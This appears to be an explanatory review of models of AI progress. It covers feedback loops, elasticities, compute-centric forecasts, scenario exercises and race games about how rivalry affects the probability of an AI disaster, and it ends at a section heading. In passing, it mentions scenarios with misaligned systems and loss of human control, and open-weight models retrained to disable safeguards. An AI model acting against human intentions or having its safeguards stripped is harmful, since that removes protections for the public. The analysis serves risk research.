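# Competition, open-weight releases and labour markets in models of AI progress

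## What is a model of AI progress, and what is a feedback channel?

A model of AI progress is an explicit account of how the effort put into building AI leads to more capable systems over time. Economists usually write one as a few equations. Other researchers set up a game between rival developers, or write a story of the coming years with dated events. People use these models to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, how fast it will improve afterwards, or how dangerous the transition will be.

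Most models of AI progress start with a laboratory's staff and machines, but the results of AI research also change the conditions for later research. A feedback channel is a path from the results of AI progress back to the speed or danger of later progress. For example, a strong new system can push a competitor to hurry, its developer can publish it for anyone to copy, or it can take over people's jobs and earn the money for more chips.

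### What goes into AI progress

The inputs are researchers, computing power and data. Computing power, or "compute", means chips together with the data centres and electricity that keep them running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, as cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

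Laboratories use compute to train the models they release, to run experiments in search of better methods, and to run finished models, which is called inference. Inference serves customers and now also powers AI agents that do research for the laboratory itself. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

Researchers and experiments together produce better methods. Modellers track these as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given capability. If last year's result takes a third of the compute this year, efficiency has tripled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of the general rate range widely, from twofold to sixfold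 a year.

Many models, including *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of economy-wide automation, multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Twice the chips and methods three times as efficient then count as six times the effective compute. This assumes the two are independent, which they probably are not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traced 88% of measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute in use. On that evidence, anything that restricts the supply of chips would also slow the improvement of methods.

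### Elasticity, and why the number 1 matters

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes when the other inputs stay constant. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses elasticities of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute in AI research. So 10% more researchers would produce about 8% more research, and 10% more compute would produce about 2% more.

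The elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency also determines whether a feedback loop dies out or accelerates. If the elasticity is 0.6, a 10% rise in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by about 6%. Because efficiency has grown more than the flow, the percentage rate of progress falls by nearly 4%. The rate stays constant at an elasticity of exactly 1 and rises above 1.

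The equation behind this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is its increase per unit of time, and $L$ is the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra researchers add. The exponent $1-\beta$ is the elasticity in question, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find after the easy ones have been found. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more researchers.

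The table applies the equation to five successive doublings of efficiency. The number of researchers stays constant and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Elasticity | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 months | 15.8 | 20.9 | 27.6 | 36.4 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

In the bottom row, the waiting times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 93 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case. No real system could follow the curve to its end, because elasticities fall as a system nears its limits. For example, software that already runs at half its theoretical best can at most double.

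So far AI has played no part in its own improvement. Once AI systems do some of the research, a second term joins the first. Better methods give better AI, better AI adds to research effort, and more research effort gives better methods. This is the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along the way. The total is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_{\text{self}} + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}$$

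The numbers in this example are invented but reasonable. The direct effect of old ideas on new ones is 0.6, and 1% more research effort yields 0.6% more improvements. While AI handles only part of the work, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by 0.5%. The core loop then contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the total is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and growth fades. If AI takes over the whole job and a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1%, the core loop contributes 0.6, and the total of 1.2 is over the threshold.

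Cunningham and colleagues call that state self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. Progress that speeds up only because companies hire more people and buy more chips does not qualify, even if the speed-up lasts for years. By their rough calibration, the loop is below the threshold for now but getting stronger.

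Other papers state the threshold in terms of the returns to research effort, $r$, which is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and describes a value above 1 as enough for acceleration once AI does all the research. The elasticity of 0.6 in the invented example is consistent with this, because it gives $r$ = 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 1.5, and growth in the example still fades until AI has taken over enough of the work.

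Chan and colleagues list several frictions besides diminishing returns. Experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more however skilled the researchers are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar limit algebraically. In the long run, research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of two processes, the growth of effective compute and the shrinking of the set of tasks that only humans can do. A feedback structure therefore does not supply a growth law by itself, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

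### Rivalry, open weights and work

Rivalry between companies or states affects how hard developers push and how much care they take. In this literature, a race is a contest in which a developer gains by arriving first and can go faster by spending less on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories of similar strength. Each shifts chips into capability research because it expects a commercial prize for arriving first. A disaster would hit all three, so each bears only part of the danger that its own haste creates. The laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research spending. Gan took the 18 months as an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and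 derived the 69 months from it.

Open-weight releases change who has a capability and when they get it. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* uses a similar definition, based on whether the weights can be downloaded for local use. "Open source" is a stricter standard. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither the training code nor the data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models.

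After release, the developer of a closed model can still watch for misuse, fix faults and withdraw the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of open weights, taken from Kapoor and colleagues (2024): wider access, easier customisation, the freedom to adapt and run the model locally, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor use. Users can also remove safeguards easily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable them.

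Suppose a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in common software. Its owner can screen customers and cut off abusers. Eight months later, another company publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Criminals can now use it without being monitored, but hospitals and small firms can also use it to find their own flaws first. The time from this release until defences are ready is the exposure window. Meanwhile, rival laboratories can study the published model and build on it, which brings them closer to the frontier, the level of the most capable models at the time.

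AI's effects on work and output change the money, people and political consent that research draws on. Money is the most obvious route. In the economic loop, AI agents take over office tasks, the revenue buys chips, and the chips train better agents. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can run through a single company's income as well as a whole country's output, so it can operate long before AI shows up in national statistics. The effect on the supply of people is less predictable. Software engineers who lose their jobs might move into AI research, or students might avoid the subject because junior posts have disappeared. As for consent, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They treat such resistance as something that could halt an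 otherwise technically possible acceleration.

### Four ways to treat a channel

A modeller can treat a channel such as competition or jobs in four ways, so asking whether a model "includes" it is too coarse. The channel can be absent, or it can be exogenous, meaning the modeller supplies a fixed number or path from outside the model. The modeller can also vary that number by hand and rerun the model. Finally, the channel can be endogenous, meaning the model calculates how it responds.

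Gan's model has examples of all four. It leaves out jobs and wages. Compute is exogenous because it doubles every six months whether the laboratories race or slow down, so a boom or slump doesn't change the number of chips. Gan varies the number of laboratories and the length of the transition by hand. The share of compute that each laboratory devotes to capability research is endogenous, since each one chooses it in response to the others.

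An exogenous path can implicitly include the effects of a feedback channel. A projection that extends the past decade's compute trend already includes the effects of that decade's rivalry and investor enthusiasm, but it won't change if either fades. Adding a separate term for rivalry may then count its effect twice.

A channel can also be endogenous without being well evidenced. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then fitted the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The choice is endogenous, but its size comes from Gan's assumption. When the transition takes less than about 13 months, no contest strength reproduces the assumed share.

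### Five outputs that share the name "risk"

Models also differ in what they report, and the word "risk" covers at least these quantities:

- The arrival date is when AI first reaches some defined ability.
- The speed of the transition is the time from one such mark to a later one.
- The size and permanence of a lead describe how far one developer or country is ahead, and whether others can catch up.
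- The probability of a disaster is the chance that, for example, people lose control of an AI system with catastrophic results.
- Exposure to misuse depends on how many people can do harm with a capability, and for how long before defences are ready.

A lead needs two measures, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes as the gap and the lag. The gap is the difference in capability at one moment, and the lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. In Gan's 18-month transition, the leader takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 on a capability index from 0 to 1, and only about 3 more to reach 1. The same gap of 0.5 is therefore a lag of about 15 months when the leader is halfway, and about 3 months when the leader finishes.

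The probability of a disaster depends on its hazard, the rate per month at which it occurs if it has not occurred yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability that the disaster has occurred by the end of the period is $P = 1 - e^{-H}$. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$ and a probability of about 11%.

Slower progress does not necessarily lower the probability of a disaster during the transition. Gan splits the hazard in two. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it accrues every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accrues with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level, but it also adds months at the current level. If all the danger were a constant state hazard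 and safety research taught nothing, each month of delay would add a month of danger, and racing could lower the probability of a disaster by bringing the arrival date forward.

Open-weight releases spread AI capabilities more widely. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, which fail when one company or state can vastly outthink the rest. It also puts dangerous tools in more hands. They add that defenders may not keep up, because AI could speed the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

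Public anger over lost jobs in the leading country could likewise delay the arrival date there and shrink its lead over a rival that carries on. Whether the delay makes a disaster less likely also depends on the rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats a follower that does not slow down as an independent source of global catastrophe, so the leader's restraint removes only the risk that the leader creates.

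Sometimes a model leaves out the figure that moves the other way. In Gan's calculation, if laboratories published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule and the probability of a disaster would fall. But that probability covers only AI escaping human control. It excludes any harm that criminals or hostile states might do with the published findings. Gan adds that real publication also reaches foreign rivals.

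## Which channels do the main models include, and which do they leave out?

The better-known forecasts of AI progress start from compute, and most of them largely leave out rivalry between laboratories, open-weight releases and the job market. Gan's model starts from that rivalry instead.

### From compute to automated work

Several of these forecasts build on Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). Davidson wanted to know whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or after many years of AI that was nearly as capable. In his framework, AI systems improve steadily as developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. He divides AI research, on both chips and software, into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do them all.

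The core feedback loop is endogenous in these models. The share of tasks AI can do and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine how much research gets done. An equation like the one Jones proposed converts that research into algorithmic efficiency, which lets the next system do more of the tasks.

With Davidson's own settings, his model has AI that can do almost everything a person can do arriving in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that newer data bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group's summary of his model lists no input for a competitor's behaviour or for published weights. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the settings and includes a rough ranking of their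 importance. The ranking covers only what the model contains, so it can't show whether a missing channel, such as competition or published weights, matters more.

Epoch AI later applied the approach to the whole economy in *GATE*, which has three modules. The development module turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. The automation module turns that compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" for each of those tasks. The macroeconomic module combines human workers, digital workers and capital to produce output, part of which pays for the next round of chips and research.

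The link between compute and tasks is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log C - \log C_{\text{start}}}{\log C_{\text{full}} - \log C_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and $f_0$ is the share at the beginning. $C$ is the effective compute behind the best system, including an allowance for letting it run longer on hard problems. Automation begins to spread at $C_{\text{start}}$ and is complete at $C_{\text{full}}$. Suppose AI can do 5% of tasks at first and full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as $C_{\text{start}}$. After the first hundredfold increase, AI is halfway along the line and can do 52.5% of tasks. Automating the rest takes another hundredfold increase.

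Users of the model choose the distance between the two thresholds, an idea from Davidson. The shorter the distance, the more abrupt the automation. Nobody knows the right value, so the model allows a wide range.

### A loop through money and a loop through research

In *GATE*, algorithmic efficiency $S$ grows according to

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

This is Jones's equation with money in place of researchers. Here $I$ is spending on software research, $\lambda$ is the return to extra spending, $\theta$ is a constant and $\phi$ replaces Jones's $\beta$. Chips have an equation of the same form. A software discovery improves every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases.

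In this model, the input to research is money, so AI speeds up research by making the world richer. The economic loop is therefore endogenous, and there is no separate core loop. Epoch AI's team defends this simplification by arguing that the number of human researchers matters less as AI takes over research. Users who think human researchers are the bottleneck can lower $\lambda$.

Several frictions slow the economic loop. The cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Chips also lose about 30% of their value a year. The model calculates the loop's speed from these cost assumptions.

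The AI Futures Project's own model, the AI Futures Model, has the opposite arrangement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes how it follows a leading AI developer's software research through three stages. AI first takes over coding, then acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Finally, it does all the research and improves itself. The modellers estimate when AI will take over coding from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a coding task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need.

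The core loop is endogenous in this model, but it does not always accelerate. With median settings, if only research taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster. Compute and human staff are fixed outside the model as "input time series", so the developer's supply of chips would be the same even if AI made it ten times richer.

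Comparing the group's new forecast with its previous one gives some idea of how much such a path can matter. With median settings, the older model's forecast for a "superhuman coder" was January 2027, and the new one's is December 2031. The group attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller effect from partly automated research, about one year to counting experiment compute as an input, and about one to updated parameters, mostly those for the growth of coding ability. The remaining year comes from assuming slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff.

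Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts his model's results by judgement to account for part of the missing economic loop. His version of the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, follows within three years of fully automated coding. He raises that to 60%, and raises the chance of a one-year transition from 26% to 30%. One of his main reasons is that the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and he attributes a sizable part of the change for slower transitions to this omission. His other main reason concerns research that needs less compute. The 17-point increase therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the economic loop, and it rests on one forecaster's intuition.

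The forecasters also use revenue as a check from outside the model. They took the leading AI companies' revenue in late 2025 to be about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. They give this extrapolation some weight in their overall views but do not trust it much, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off.

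Later revisions have moved the dates earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a shift of similar size. The group's second-quarter update improved the modelling and evidence and moved the dates slightly earlier still.

### What happens to the workers

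These updates define an Automated Coder as existing once the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Although the definition refers to jobs, what the engineers do next has no effect on the forecast. If the layoffs changed the supply of researchers, the modellers would have to change the path of human labour by hand.

*GATE* has two settings for workers displaced by AI. By default, everyone whose task AI takes over moves at once to a task that AI cannot yet do. In the alternative, nobody moves, because each worker has skills for a single task. The choice matters because tasks in the model are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another, just as a hospital with unlimited automated paperwork still needs nurses.

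The formula for the total amount of effective work, $W$, is

$$W = \left(\int_0^1 w_i^{\,\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0$$

where $w_i$ is the work, human and digital, that goes into task $i$. The table works through a case with $\rho = -1$, which is an invented but permissible value. It starts with one unit of human work on every task and allows unlimited digital workers wherever AI can do the task.

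| Share of tasks automated | Effective work if everyone moves | Effective work if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |

If AI takes over half the tasks and all the displaced workers move to the other half, those tasks get twice as many workers. If nobody moves, they remain as short of workers as before. The difference grows as fewer human tasks remain, because those tasks limit total output.

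The example exaggerates the effect, since real digital workers need compute and are limited in number. Output also depends on buildings, machines and land. Epoch AI's team says that the choice between the two settings usually has only a modest effect on the path of output. Real labour markets lie somewhere between the two, with workers who retrain, spend time unemployed or cannot easily move house. The team lists the lack of such cases among the model's limitations.

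In this model, job losses can slow AI research only by lowering output, which leaves less to invest. The research equation does not include researchers, so engineers who lose their jobs cannot move into research. The model has a single representative household, an average consumer who stands for everybody, so anger over job losses cannot stop a data centre. The model also reports no wages, which removes one way of checking it. Wages and interest rates would respond to expected automation, and economists could compare the model's values with real ones.

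### One planner and one leading project

In *GATE*, a "benevolent social planner" makes the investment decisions. This imaginary decision-maker, a device economists use, controls the world's output and divides it between consumption and investment to maximize people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for somewhat less. In the standard version, the planner also knows in advance how automation will unfold. In an optional setting, the planner instead considers several possible paths, some of which level off before full automation, and rules paths out as evidence arrives.

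The planner in Epoch AI's model has no rivals, so the motive to race that drives the laboratories in Gan's model cannot arise. Epoch AI's team acknowledges that its model omits competitive investment, market power and the strategic timing of releases. The model therefore cannot predict, for instance, whether a more concentrated industry would withhold new capabilities or rush them out.

The closest thing to a market is an optional "wedge" on research spending. Companies tend to spend less on research than a planner would, because others learn from their discoveries and they capture only part of the benefit. With a wedge of 2, the planner treats each dollar of research as if it were fifty cents, and invests less. Epoch AI's team also presents the wedge as a way to explore over-investment, so a user could imitate a race with it, but would have to choose the size of the effect. The wedge acts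 only on spending, so it cannot represent neglected safety.

Policy experiments have a similar limit. Users can cap the size of training runs or tax chips, but the model has only one planner, so these policies apply to the whole world. It cannot represent a country that slows down while a rival continues, which is the case *Agreements Have a Clock* addresses.

Open-weight releases would change little in *GATE*, because it assumes that trained weights can be copied any number of times without retraining and that every automated task uses the frontier system. There is therefore no lag between the frontier and everyone else. This resembles a world in which every developer publishes its best model immediately, except that *GATE*'s planner never misuses the models.

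The AI Futures Model has a similar omission for a different reason. It forecasts what a leading project can do and when. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* does not list a close competitor, or a published model that outsiders can build on, among the inputs. A change in the distance between leader and follower can therefore affect the forecast only if someone first translates it into more compute or staff for the leader.

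Neither model reports a probability of disaster. *GATE* produces figures for the economy, automation, the division of resources and technology trends, while the AI Futures Model produces dates and speeds. Adding a race to either might change the arrival date, but the results would not include the extra danger from neglected safety. Modelling rivalry properly would mean adding a hazard as well, as Gan does.

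### Rivals and stolen weights in a written scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a written scenario with quantitative forecasts, in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by one of the contributors, summarises the plot. AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. They pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The American government brings the AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors. China steals the weights of the leading American system and stays almost level, and an arms race follows.

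Theft of this kind is a very fast form of diffusion, because a rival gets the finished system without the years of spending that produced it. Readers disagree about how the scenario treats open models, a question best discussed with the evidence on open-weight releases.

The forecasts behind the story do not include such theft. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes both the timelines model and the takeoff model, which estimated how quickly AI would go from superhuman coding to superintelligence. For each step up in ability, the takeoff model began with the time the existing human staff would need to do the research alone. The forecasters then estimated how much AI would speed up the work. The model held compute constant during this period, and each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerated through the core loop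 alone.

These numbers would have been the same if China had stolen nothing. In the story, rivalry explains why governments and companies carry on despite the danger, but not how fast the technology advances. The race can therefore be convincing even if the dates are wrong, and it gives no extra reason to believe them.

A story can include more than an equation because its writers need only decide what happens. But Lifland explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, that detailed statements are less likely to be true than vague ones, though they give people something specific to examine. The story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but his median had moved later by publication. He has also said that he does not expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain, the story's fictional American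 company.

The AI Futures Project also uses the story's setting for a tabletop exercise, in which participants play through what happens next. The game starts around April 2027, with China close behind and running its own copy of the stolen system, because the group regards later events as much harder to predict. Most games end with superintelligence. In some of these, governments do too little and the leading company ends up with the power, and whether the AI follows human intentions also varies. Rivalry changes from game to game with the players' choices, but a handful of players cannot provide a reliable estimate of how states would behave.

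### Uncertainties set by hand

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures to test policy against. It names six uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Access includes how open systems will perform against closed ones. Of the forecasts and scenarios discussed so far, only this one treats rivalry, open models and jobs as separate factors.

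The office first built such scenarios in 2023. It chose five uncertainties and set two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. Analysts then compared the outcomes in pairs and discarded inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. Experts voted to select five of these. The 2026 edition uses broadly the same method and separates labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs.

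In each scenario, progress in AI capability up to 2030 slows, continues or takes off. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes little disruption. Progress also slows in "Open Frontier", but access spreads widely, job displacement is considerable and many harms are hard to contain with security measures. Progress continues in both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", which differ in cooperation, access and job losses. In "Take-Off", AI is very capable, systems are misaligned, job displacement is widespread and developers neglect safety as they race each other.

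The first pair of scenarios is useful because it illustrates how wide access can cause serious trouble even if progress at the frontier slows down. It does not isolate the effect of access, because adoption, job losses and security change at the same time. The analysts also asked whether conditions such as weak cooperation and rapid progress were compatible, which doesn't establish how much weaker cooperation would speed progress up. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities and presents the scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty. That may be enough for a department that wants to know whether its plans would work in several different futures.

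### Why modellers leave channels out

The reason given most often for leaving channels out of the economic models is tractability, meaning whether a computer can solve the equations in reasonable time. Epoch AI's *GATE* uses a single planner partly for this reason. Partial movement of workers between jobs would also make the model harder to solve, because the planner would have to assign each worker based on which tasks AI will automate next, while the investments that determine this depend on where the workers are. For the same reason, *GATE* leaves out productivity gains from AI speeding up research in other fields. In many settings, including them would make growth accelerate without limit, and the planner would have to weigh infinite future consumption.

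Lack of evidence is another reason for the omissions. The team wanted to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", since a model with rival companies needs assumptions about how many there are, how they compete and what they can keep secret. It also left out the difference between physical and mental tasks because there are no good measurements of their relative value. But missing data is a weaker justification than it seems, because many parameters the model does include are also highly uncertain. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model's numerical predictions are unreliable, and recommends using it for the broad pattern of events.

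Some omissions reflect a model's purpose. Epoch AI's team cites the model's "relatively limited interest in labor markets" as one reason it treats tasks simply. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios because officials are meant to use the scenarios to test policies.

None of the modellers argues that a channel is too slow to matter, although a factory takes years to build and a transition driven by software could be over in months. Lifland comes closest when he notes that automating hardware and the wider economy takes longer than automating software research. But he thinks even a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference, so he puts their effect at the longer end of the forecast, where it has time to work.

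Epoch AI's team gives no reason for leaving open-weight releases out of *GATE*. The paper's limitations section has seven headings, from missing data to the treatment of jobs, and none concerns open releases or rival states. The most likely reason is that the model has a single planner. When one actor owns all the AI, the model has no one else who could get access to it or use it. Adding open releases would therefore require a second actor before it required any data about open models.

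### The models side by side

The table includes four more models, each built around a particular channel. In a game by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competing teams can move faster by taking less care. The American research institute RAND models two competing blocs, and Burtsev's network model covers advances that pass between developers. Cunningham and colleagues connect research and the economy through elasticities. For these four, the table shows only the main channel. A dash anywhere in the table leaves open whether the model includes that channel.

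| Model | What drives progress | What it reports | Rivalry | Open weights | Jobs, wages and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Training compute, and research that AI gradually takes over | Arrival date, speed of the transition | Not among the listed inputs | Not among the listed inputs | Includes the automation of productive tasks |
| *GATE* | Spending on chips and research | Output, investment, share of tasks automated | Absent; users can imitate it with a wedge on research | Absent | Investment endogenous; movement of workers set by hand; wages absent |
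| AI Futures Model | Compute, staff, automated coding and research taste | Dates of milestones, speed of the transition | Absent | Absent | Compute and staff exogenous; wider automation absent |
| *AI 2027*, the story | Events chosen by the writers | Dated events | Written into the plot, with stolen weights | Disputed | – |
| *AI 2027*, timelines and takeoff models | Growth in coding ability, and AI's speed-up of research | Dates of milestones, speed of the transition | Absent | Absent | Human staff exogenous; no growth in compute during takeoff |
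| *AI Scenarios 2030* | A capability trajectory set by hand | Five narratives without probabilities | Set by hand, as global cooperation | Set by hand, as model access | Displacement set by hand |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Teams' ability and how little care they take | Probability of a disaster | Endogenous: each team chooses its level of safety | – | – |
| RAND's two-bloc model | – | The course of a lead between blocs | Two competing blocs | – | – |
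| Burtsev's network model | Advances passing between developers | Speed of the field | – | Sharing between developers | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Researchers, compute and better methods | Whether progress becomes self-sustaining | – | – | Economic loop from output or revenue to compute |

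## How does racing between rivals change the chance of a disaster?

The danger of a race depends on how much care each developer gives up to finish first. Economists and political scientists study such choices as games, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Much of the work on AI races builds on a short game from 2013, and some later games contradict the advice drawn from it.

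### One winner, decided by skill and haste

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$, with every value between 0 and a maximum $\mu$ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety level $s$, its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

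A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. At $e=0$ it does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the gap between them is $\Delta$. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be while still winning. The follower can overtake it by setting its own safety below $s-\Delta$, and would then succeed with a probability just under $s-\Delta$. If it stays behind, it gets $s(1-e)$, the probability that the leader succeeds multiplied by the value the follower puts on that success. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

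$$s(1-e) \ \ge\ s-\Delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses the highest safety that satisfies this condition, so its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity $e$, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of a disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.4 and lowers the probability to 60%. A leader whose lead is at least as large as $e$ can take every precaution.

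To get the probability before anyone knows how large the gap will be, one averages over all possible gaps. If both capabilities lie between 0 and 1, small gaps are more common than large ones, and the density of a gap $\Delta$ is $2(1-\Delta)$. The probability of a disaster is then

$$P=\int_0^e \left(1-\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)2(1-\Delta)\,d\Delta \;=\; e-\frac{e^2}{3}.$$

This gives 2/3 at $e=1$ and 5/12 (about 42%) at $e=0.5$. Even at $e=0.1$, when the teams hardly mind losing, the result is nearly 10%.

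These figures assume $\mu=1$, which means that a team can make up for the largest possible difference in skill by dropping all its precautions. If skill matters three times as much ($\mu=3$), the probability at $e=1$ falls from 67% to 30%. Nobody has measured $\mu$ for AI. The game also doesn't model time, so it cannot show whether racing makes AI arrive sooner.

### More teams and more information

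Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which each team knows everyone's. The table shows results from the paper's formulas with $\mu=1$.

| What each team knows | Two teams, $e=1$ | Two teams, $e=0.5$ | Five teams, $e=1$ | Five teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
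| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader cuts corners if a rival is close behind. If enmity between teams is low, this full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, because a team that sees it is well ahead has less reason to cut corners. The paper's advice is therefore to share more information where enmity is low and skill counts for little, and to keep capabilities secret where enmity is high or skill counts for a lot.

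In every row of the table, a disaster is more likely with five teams than with two at the same enmity. But extra teams can make a disaster less likely if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the probability from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

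In Gan's model, a disaster also becomes more likely as laboratories are added, but for different reasons. Each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates, and it has more rivals to take the commercial prize from. The probability of a disaster is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the useful result is the direction of change. In another version of the model, each extra laboratory adds its own danger instead of dividing a fixed total. Each laboratory may then race less hard, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

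### When it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

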